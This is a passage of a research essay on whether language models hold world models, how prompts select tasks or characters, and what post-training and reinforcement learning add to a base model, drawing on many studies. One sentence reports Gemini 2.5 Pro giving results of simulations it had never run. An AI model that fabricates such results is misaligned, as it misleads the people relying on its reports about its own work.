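Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 points in time, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were, so the models first had to recognise gravity in ten very small numbers. An LLM could fail to do this and still have a model of gravity.

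Older evidence suggests that language models' answers depend partly on how common the text and the task are. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. Language models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a probable sequence. They also did better on common versions of tasks than on rare ones. For example, they were better at decoding a message when every letter was shifted by 13 places, a popular cipher online, than when every letter was shifted by 12.

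McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than the earlier models on the rare tasks, and formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy at decoding shifted messages ranged from 47% when the answer was improbable text to 92% when it was probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens for improbable answers. OpenAI has since released far stronger reasoning models, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

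Sensitivity to probability doesn't rule out an internal procedure for the task. Someone decoding a smudged message also does better if the message makes sense, because expectations help to correct mistakes. The gap between shifts of 13 and 12 is stronger evidence against a single general procedure for shifting letters, which should handle both equally well. It suggests that the models had partly learned the popular shift of 13 as a separate skill. *Embers of Autoregression* still concludes that it is remarkable for a next-word predictor to do such tasks at all.

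### Predicting what happens next

The best evidence on the other side comes from language models trained to simulate an environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, recorded agents acting in five text-based environments and fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's response to each action. This is close to the task that LeCun sets for a world model.

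They measured how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly. For longer runs, they let an agent act inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned Qwen model, with the ratio averaged over seven agents, alongside those for a much larger model with only three examples in its prompt.

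| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Exact matching is too strict for some of these environments, since two differently worded responses can describe the same state. In ALFWorld, the simulations also remained accurate in new layouts and new types of room, so the fine-tuned models had learned more than particular floor plans.

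The simulators could also help an agent avoid mistakes. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents try the purchase in the simulation first. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53.3%. More checks did not always help, because the repeated attempts changed how the agents behaved.

The simulators fail under clear conditions. They drifted in WebShop, where they had to invent search results. When the researchers started the simulation from real results instead, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. Accuracy in the three more structured environments levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs, while for StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. The simulators were also less reliable with weaker agents, whose actions differed from those of GPT-4o, which had produced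 the training data. In SciWorld, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the simulator was trained on GPT-4o's runs alone, and 0.81 when it was trained on the same number of runs from four different agents.

These results don't meet the compression test, because nobody compared different histories that lead to the same state. The consistency ratio compares overall success rates, so an agent can succeed in both worlds even if the simulation gets some details wrong. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulators received a full description of the starting state, which a reader of ordinary text never has. The high scores came from models with special training. The prompted models captured some of how these environments work, but much less reliably.

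### How much incoherence a world model can bear

People's mental maps are inconsistent too. Many people think San Diego is west of Reno because most of California is west of Nevada, but San Diego is further east. Nobody concludes from this that they have no mental map of the United States. The comparison with human drivers is also a little unfair, because a driver who takes a wrong turn can read the street signs, whereas the taxi models had to work out their position from only a list of moves.

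This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Someone who knows a city can cope with an occasional detour, and the model trained on shortest routes often couldn't. A map can be approximate and still count as a map if most of its streets are in the right place. One way to tell an approximate map from an incoherent one is to correct one part of the model's state and see whether its later behaviour improves. Correcting the taxi's position helped the random-walk model because the model had a good map on which to place it.

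Marcus's demand for an explicit model of the world is most convincing here. The shortest-route model looked excellent until something slightly unusual happened, so good performance isn't enough. The random-walk model counts against any claim that next-token training can't produce an accurate map. But it doesn't meet his standard either, because it can forget the taxi's position on a long trip, which an ordinary navigation program that stores the position doesn't do. When the model fails to use its map properly, the map's accuracy is of little help to someone who needs correct directions.

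Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers study how well a model performs each of the abilities involved, such as representing places, tracking its position and choosing a route, instead of asking whether it has a world model. This would settle some of the dispute, because the two sides often judge different abilities. It would not settle how reliable the whole has to be, which depends on what people want to use it for.

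The variety of the training data seems to matter most. Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on shortest routes. On the compression test, a network trained on random Othello games scored 0.98 and one trained on championship games scored 0. Simulators trained on several agents worked better with unfamiliar ones. Human text may be closer to the shortest routes and championship games, since people mostly write about sensible actions in familiar situations. But it also contains accidents, mistakes and fiction, and is far more varied than any list of taxi routes. If the pattern holds for language models, their internal models of the world should be least coherent about actions that people rarely take or whose results they rarely write down.

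## How a prompt selects a task

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour learned from a prompt temporary, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt's effect depends only on the conversation's text and the activations computed from it, and it ends once that text is gone from the model's context.

A program can carry a prompt's effect into later sessions by saving text from one session and putting it into the prompt of the next, which is how many assistants remember their users. The model's weights still don't change, and deleting the saved text removes the effect. The effect becomes permanent only if developers later train the model on the conversation.

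In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. For example, if one event implies another, the second can't be less likely than the first. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the tests for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, so that the models could see their earlier answers and fit the later ones to them, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one test in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Much of the consistency therefore seems to come from the text of the conversation, which counts against the idea that a model answers every prompt from a single set of beliefs.

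### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or instructions in the prompt. Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and lists of unrelated examples look different from ordinary prose, so it was unclear why GPT-3 could do it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the ability comes from the coherence of the documents a model is trained on. For example, a short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers this pattern from the first sentences predicts the later ones better. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can infer the pattern in the same way and answer "Polish".

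Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

By Bayes' rule, the weight P(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt given that concept. Suppose the prompt is "France–Paris, Australia–Canberra, Turkey–" and only two concepts are possible. The numbers here are invented.

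| | "Largest city" | "Capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of France–Paris | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of Australia–Canberra | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.0072 | 0.162 |
| Posterior probability | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The prompt only changes which of two known tasks is more probable, naming a country's capital or naming its largest city. Paris is both, so the French example doesn't change the probabilities. Australia's capital is Canberra but its largest city is Sydney, so the Australian example moves nearly all the probability to "capital", and the model should answer Ankara rather than Istanbul for Turkey.

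The same calculation is simpler with log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because evidence then adds up:

log(0.2/0.8) + log(0.9/0.9) + log(0.9/0.01) = −1.39 + 0 + 4.50 = 3.11

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the right concept becomes more probable than any other and the prediction becomes as good as possible. The main condition is that each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. No biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump is misleading evidence. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for every jump.

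In a test of the theory, small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts got better at completing prompts as the examples became longer or more numerous. When the training data came from a single concept, extra examples didn't help, which fits the claim that the networks learn to infer concepts because training requires them to tell documents apart.

The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the training data included the prompt's concept. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it therefore does not establish the result for arbitrary prompts in natural language. Theorists still defend the general idea. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), uncertainty about which task the prompt calls for limits performance, as does the quality of the earlier training. In the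 example above, even an ideal predictor would have answered Istanbul if it had seen only France–Paris.

### Where real models depart from this account

The best evidence that something similar happens in real models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of questionnaire answers from someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or a belief that life has no meaning, then asked the model whether it would make a new statement. Half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model could not match the trait by repeating one answer. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the trait changed slowly at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.

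They also added a steering vector to the activations, a direction that makes the trait more or less pronounced. One formula described both interventions:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used for fitting. So examples in the prompt and edits to the activations seem to act on the same quantity, and one can partly replace the other. But the formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses, and Bigelow and colleagues considered only two alternatives at a time.

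The exponent makes this different from the simple calculation with capitals. If the examples were independent evidence, α would be 0 and 16 examples would count four times as much as 4, but if α were 0.5, they would count only twice as much. This discounting may be reasonable, since repeated answers from one questionnaire are partly redundant, but because of it, textbook updating with independent examples would overestimate the effect of a long prompt.

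Order is a bigger problem. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial in which a model is given the outcomes for 50 patients and must predict the outcome for another. It could predict this directly or first generate outcomes for some other patients. The generated outcomes contain no new evidence, so the two predictions should agree on average. In tests on simple artificial data, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones.

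Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but their result only rules out Bayesian inference by a predictor that treats the order of examples as irrelevant. Order nearly always matters in human writing, so a good predictor of text has some reason to be sensitive to it. Xie and colleagues' toy networks were also sensitive to order, with accuracy varying by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples were rearranged. This sensitivity is still a problem for someone who knows that the order of the patients is irrelevant and gets different predictions when it changes.

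Models can also do Bayesian inference by writing out the calculation. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, and asked for updated probabilities after each result. Without written reasoning, all five models finished by giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal experimenter would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal once it could execute code. These results concern explicit calculation, so they provide little evidence about how a network infers a task from a few examples before it has written anything.

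### Finding the task inside the network

If a prompt selects a task, the selection should be visible in the activations. Two groups found a representation of the selected task in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". The last arrow's vector in the residual stream could contain information about corn as well as the rule. They therefore replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", and saved the arrow's vector from an intermediate layer as the task vector. Then they gave the model a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the task vector.

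On 18 simple tasks, including translation, grammar and capitals, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy with the vector, but reached only 10–20% without it. The vector could also override examples still in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from prompts that added "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet but the vector was for capitalising, it capitalised 77% of the time.

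Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier positions. The researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffled the example answers in prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output of one head at a time. They counted a head as important if this made the correct answer more probable.

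"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects the ten most important of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. The paper adds this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network and measures accuracy on six tasks, using only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

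| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a text ended by saying that a given word "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced the word's antonym 2.4% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%. Function vectors had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they trigger later computation that finds the answer, rather than containing the answer themselves. This is close to link 3, in which a small signal selects among abilities stored in the weights.

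Later results are less consistent. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained networks from scratch and found that task vectors emerged only with certain input formats and enough capacity, and remained noisy. Adding a training objective that rewarded the networks for using task vectors made the vectors stronger. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) chose the important heads separately for each task, whereas Todd and colleagues had used one set for all tasks. Even so, inserting function vectors into prompts without examples had not yet worked on Gemma 3 models. It is unclear whether these models represent tasks differently or the method needs adjusting.

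Researchers also disagree about what the vector encodes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted combination of the examples and acts like a single representative example. If so, a task vector should fail whenever one example isn't enough to identify the rule. The vector may also be only part of the explanation, since *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats function vectors as one mechanism among others. Hendel and colleagues studied only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they expected that complex tasks might need more than one vector. A request to review a contract may therefore not be stored in the same way as "give the antonym".

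### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Choosing between "capital" and "largest city" requires a model to recognise a task it has already learned. Learning a new task from the prompt is harder, and Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't cover it. When they gave their toy networks prompts generated from concepts absent from the training data, in-context learning failed.

It is often hard to tell which of the two has happened. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama on sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels swapped. The model learned the new labels from examples, and the same formula fitted. This mapping was probably rare in its training data, but judging sentiment and renaming categories are both common. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle unseen concepts by combining familiar parts. Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors can to some extent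 produce a combined task, which gives this suggestion some support. A better test would use a structure that the model can't assemble from things it knows.

Lepori and colleagues arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a square grid or a line, without telling the model. For a grid, the prompt contained a random walk, a long list of words in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. For a line, it contained randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. Earlier research had found that a model's representations of the words gradually come to match such a layout. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and for OLMo 2 13B. So a prompt can build a new structure in a model's representations, as well as select an existing one.

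The models could barely use the map. They reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when they had to do so immediately, but struggled when a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the prediction, although their representations were about equally good in both cases. Continuing the walk correctly doesn't require a map, because a model can copy a word that followed the current one earlier in the list.

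The main test ruled out such copying. The prompt gave the walk, then usually ten examples of a rule, such as "give the word two steps down", and then a new word to apply it to. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so a model has to combine what it knows about several neighbours. Each condition had 1,000 random arrangements of the words. The open models did poorly, with at most about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid. For rules with a single step, guessing one of the neighbours would give about 33% on that grid and 53% on the shorter line.

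Some of the open models got more than 75% right on the 4×4 grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. In the models' activations, the representations of the words matched the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. This suggests that the models built a map while reading the walk but largely failed to carry it over to the next part of the prompt.

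Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which can reason at length before answering. Some did well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, even when the walk was 1,500 words long. The Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt gave the coordinates. They could usually tell that a walk came from a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, which is much easier than locating each word on it. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

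Filbry and colleagues' protein worlds were also new to the models, but reasoning models handled the simple version almost perfectly, probably because the prompt described those worlds explicitly. Models seem much better at using new structure that is described in words than structure they have picked up from a pattern. For implicit patterns, then, selection still better describes what a prompt does.

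### A task or a character

A prompt may also select a character to perform the task. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a base model is best compared to the laws of physics in a simulation, and the characters in its text to things inside the simulation. A character can have goals or false beliefs that the model doesn't have. Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as role-playing in *Nature* in 2023. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the user asks for the final answer several times, the chatbot may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies, because it was playing someone with an object in mind and had never settled on one itself.

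Andreas gives the idea a more formal structure. An author has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I, which in turn leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

The model has to infer the author from the text, and Andreas notes that it does not assume any particular one at the start. Each new word, including those the model has just produced, narrows down who could be writing. A random choice early in a text can therefore fix the beliefs behind the rest of it.

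Anthropic's 2026 persona selection account applies this idea to chatbots. According to this account, a network learns to simulate many characters from text, and post-training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. An ordinary request would then give this default character a task.

The Bayesian formula is compatible with both descriptions, because "concept" may stand for either a task or a character. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted both personality traits and swapped sentiment labels. The descriptions differ in how far the effect of the examples should spread. Examples that select a task should change little besides how the model does that task, while examples that select a character should also change behaviour they never mention. For instance, if several careless answers about geography select a character, the model should be careless about medicine too.

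Existing evidence supports both descriptions. The antonym vector changes one operation in the middle of a sentence and need not change the narrator. In chess, by contrast, Karvonen could improve or weaken a network's play by changing its estimate of the players' skill, which is a fact about a character. The questionnaire results could fit either description. The model generalised from some of a person's opinions to others, but always in the same format, so it may have learned only how to fill in that questionnaire. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone who asks a chatbot to answer as a tired doctor is choosing both an operation and a character, and a model could represent them separately.

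### What happens to the knowledge that isn't selected

While a model is listing capitals, it still has the weights that encode largest cities, but it may not use them. It might never compute that Istanbul is Turkey's largest city, or compute it without any effect on the answer, or compute it and give "Istanbul" a slightly higher probability as a result. The Bayesian example fits the last possibility, because "largest city" still has a 4% probability of being the task. But the formula describes only the model's predictions, which a network could produce in several ways.

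The experiments in which an inserted vector overrides the examples show that a model can easily be switched to an unselected task, but not that it was already working on that task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) goes further, claiming that models can learn several tasks from context at the same time. Knowledge can also be present but idle. Editing Claude's representation of "Spanish", for example, did not affect its continuation of a Spanish passage, and the open models' word maps were mostly idle in the same way. Claude's representations of "fake" and "fraud" while it read fabricated search results suggest that it also computes things nobody asked about. So "switched off" is too strong as a general description, although a question about capitals presumably activates very little knowledge of contract law.

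Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the prompt about capitals and probing its activations at each layer for "Istanbul". They could compare the result with a prompt about currencies, since the word "Turkey" alone might activate "Istanbul". If "Istanbul" appeared more strongly with the capitals prompt, they could remove it and see whether the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If it appeared only after they inserted a vector for "largest city", that would be good evidence that the prompt had kept the model from using this knowledge.

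The difference matters most when something important falls outside the task. Suppose a user asks a model to translate a letter in which someone describes heart attack symptoms, and the model returns only the translation. It may not have detected the emergency, or it may have detected it but given no warning because the user asked for a translation. The output would be the same in both cases, but in the second a better instruction might be enough to get a warning.

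## What further training changes

Most people use chatbots and agents that developers have post-trained, and few ever prompt a base model. Calling a post-trained system a temporarily steered world model is still fair if post-training mostly selected among abilities the base model already had, but less so if it added or destroyed abilities.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) gave the selection view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, meaning training to behave as users want, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* used only 1,000 examples, in which the questions varied but the answers shared a consistent style, and the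 resulting model followed instructions well.

Words like "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to settle much. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. They ask how short a program P can be and still reach performance δ on a task T, if it has access to the weights θ of a model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

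The program may contain a prompt, extra weights or compressed training examples, so the formula can be used to compare different ways of adapting a model by the same measure. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

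On mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were sometimes enough for strong performance. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Purely pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their performance levelled off, while post-trained models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. The base model therefore makes good performance possible, but reaching its best performance takes a lot of further information, which post-training presumably supplies.

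Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked at what fine-tuning does inside a network. In one experiment, they started with a small transformer that could count how often one letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. They arranged the fine-tuning data so that the two counts always differed by the same number q. The network could then keep its old ability f and add a small correction g:

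g(f(x)) = f(x) + q

They call such a correction a wrapper. It gives wrong answers when the two counts differ by some other number. Removing a few weights or neurons could make a network start using its old ability again, and a few steps of training on the original task also brought the ability back. A linear probe could still read off the old answers. The researchers found similar effects in networks trained on artificial grammars and on simple children's stories. All of these networks were small, and the fine-tuning made only small adjustments at each step, which favours wrappers over deeper changes.

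Other results fit the hypothesis less well. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the part of alignment that restyles its output. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on school mathematics and a truthfulness test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that task performance grew as a power law of the number of fine-tuning examples and that post-training could help models use knowledge they had not learned in pretraining. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

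### Whether reinforcement learning adds or selects

The dispute has been sharpest over reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured its effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

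pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Given 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its score for a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%, but its score for 128 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning for the 25 hardest school problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient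 at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ones.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model has to change to get the benefit of further training. It ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the answer except at the positions, about 4% of the total, where the two models' top choices for the next token differed. At those positions, the trained model supplied the token.

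| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, which looks like selection in a literal sense. But the selection takes skill. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, yet inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. Making the base model's most likely answers even more likely didn't help on these problems either. The few borrowed tokens also had a large effect on the rest of the text, nearly doubling the length of the answers.

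In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. The problems used arithmetic with relabelled numbers and asked for either the result of a series of operations or the unknown starting number. A model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suited one type of problem. On harder problems, a model that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and one that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. A model that had seen a random mixture of both reached at least 95% because it learned which method to use for each problem. It also got better at carrying out the methods, but no new method appeared.

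The evidence that reinforcement learning can add to what a model can do comes mainly from studies of how models combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models separate functions without showing them combined. They report that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, which they count as a new skill. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses a puzzle in which a model must reach a target number by arithmetic. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C or a longer variant of it, and the trained model still learned to use this form. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzles.

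*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu taught small models to rotate a string of digits and to add three to its first digit. Some models also saw a few examples that combined the two operations. All the models in the table could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own.

| Model and number of combined examples | Solved per attempt, before → after | Solved at least once in 64, before → after |
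|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Training can only reinforce a correct answer that the model produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about problems just beyond a model's reach, which would teach it the most but give it no signal. The Gemma result is consistent with this, because Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes were enough. When a model already solves most problems occasionally, reinforcement learning mainly makes it more reliable. When it rarely solves them but has the component skills, the same training can expand the range of problems it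 solves within any practical number of attempts.

However, a model that has learned individual skills can still fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills but mostly failed at problems that required two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts contains the solution in some sense, but someone who needs an answer can't do much with it unless they can check all 256 answers. A model that learns to combine two operations it already knew has also gained a new ability in any practical sense. Sutskever's 2023 statement that post-training taught no new knowledge was therefore too strong as a general rule, although much of the measured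 gain comes from selecting among things the model could already do. These experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what the largest developers' much longer training runs can add.

### Acting and predicting

Training that favours some answers also makes others less likely. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, the base model's answers began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model's in only 3.2. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, argue that turning a predictor into an agent brings such losses. They use "world model" to mean a model that predicts arbitrary text well, which is a weaker requirement than any of the three senses described earlier.

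They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. The measure was perplexity. If L is the average loss per token in bits, then

perplexity = 2ᴸ

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on web pages, scientific papers and recent news, and even on conversations with chat assistants, which they should predict best.

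Li and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on each type of text to test whether the change was superficial enough for a little retraining to undo. The RLHF models still did worse. They were also worse at ranking the possible next tokens, so distorted probabilities don't fully explain the gap. The researchers claim only that recovering the lost ability isn't trivial, and more retraining might have recovered it.

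The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They were slightly more uncertain than the base models on text written by people.

To see where this confidence comes from, Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with a program biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens still appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, for example, the model wrote the same long phrases in the same order in nearly every answer, with varying text in between. The researchers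 call these phrases anchor spans and think they act as an implicit outline. The base model's answers had no such structure.

Their explanation starts with errors. If every token had a 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens would go wrong at least once in 63% of cases. A base model then makes things worse, because it treats its own mistake as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. The Bellman equation from reinforcement learning expresses the general problem:

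V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The value of a state depends on the immediate reward for an action and on the states that may follow, with later rewards discounted. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, planning is pointless. For a language model, much of this randomness comes from its own later choices. For instance, promising the reader three examples is a good idea only if the later text will provide them. An agent therefore gains by making its own later choices predictable, whereas a good predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text.

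This is a convincing account of why agents repeat themselves, but it doesn't show that they must become worse at predicting what other people write. A network could be sure of its own answer in a chat and suitably uncertain when continuing a newspaper article. Li and colleagues reply that prompts rarely specify everything and that a network of fixed size has to give something up, but they didn't measure how much capacity either ability takes. The loss could also be ordinary forgetting, since RLHF doesn't reward the prediction of arbitrary text. Training networks of several sizes, each on both tasks at once, would help separate these explanations.

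In the later experiment with borrowed tokens, the combination of two models kept nearly all of the accuracy but lost less variety. It began its answers in 9.7 different ways on average. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model may be due to chance. So answers can improve without the full loss of variety. But the method needs both sets of weights at every step, which makes it similar to the system Li and colleagues suggest, where a predictor is combined with an agent. The experiment leaves open whether one network could do both jobs equally well.

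### Why narrow training spreads

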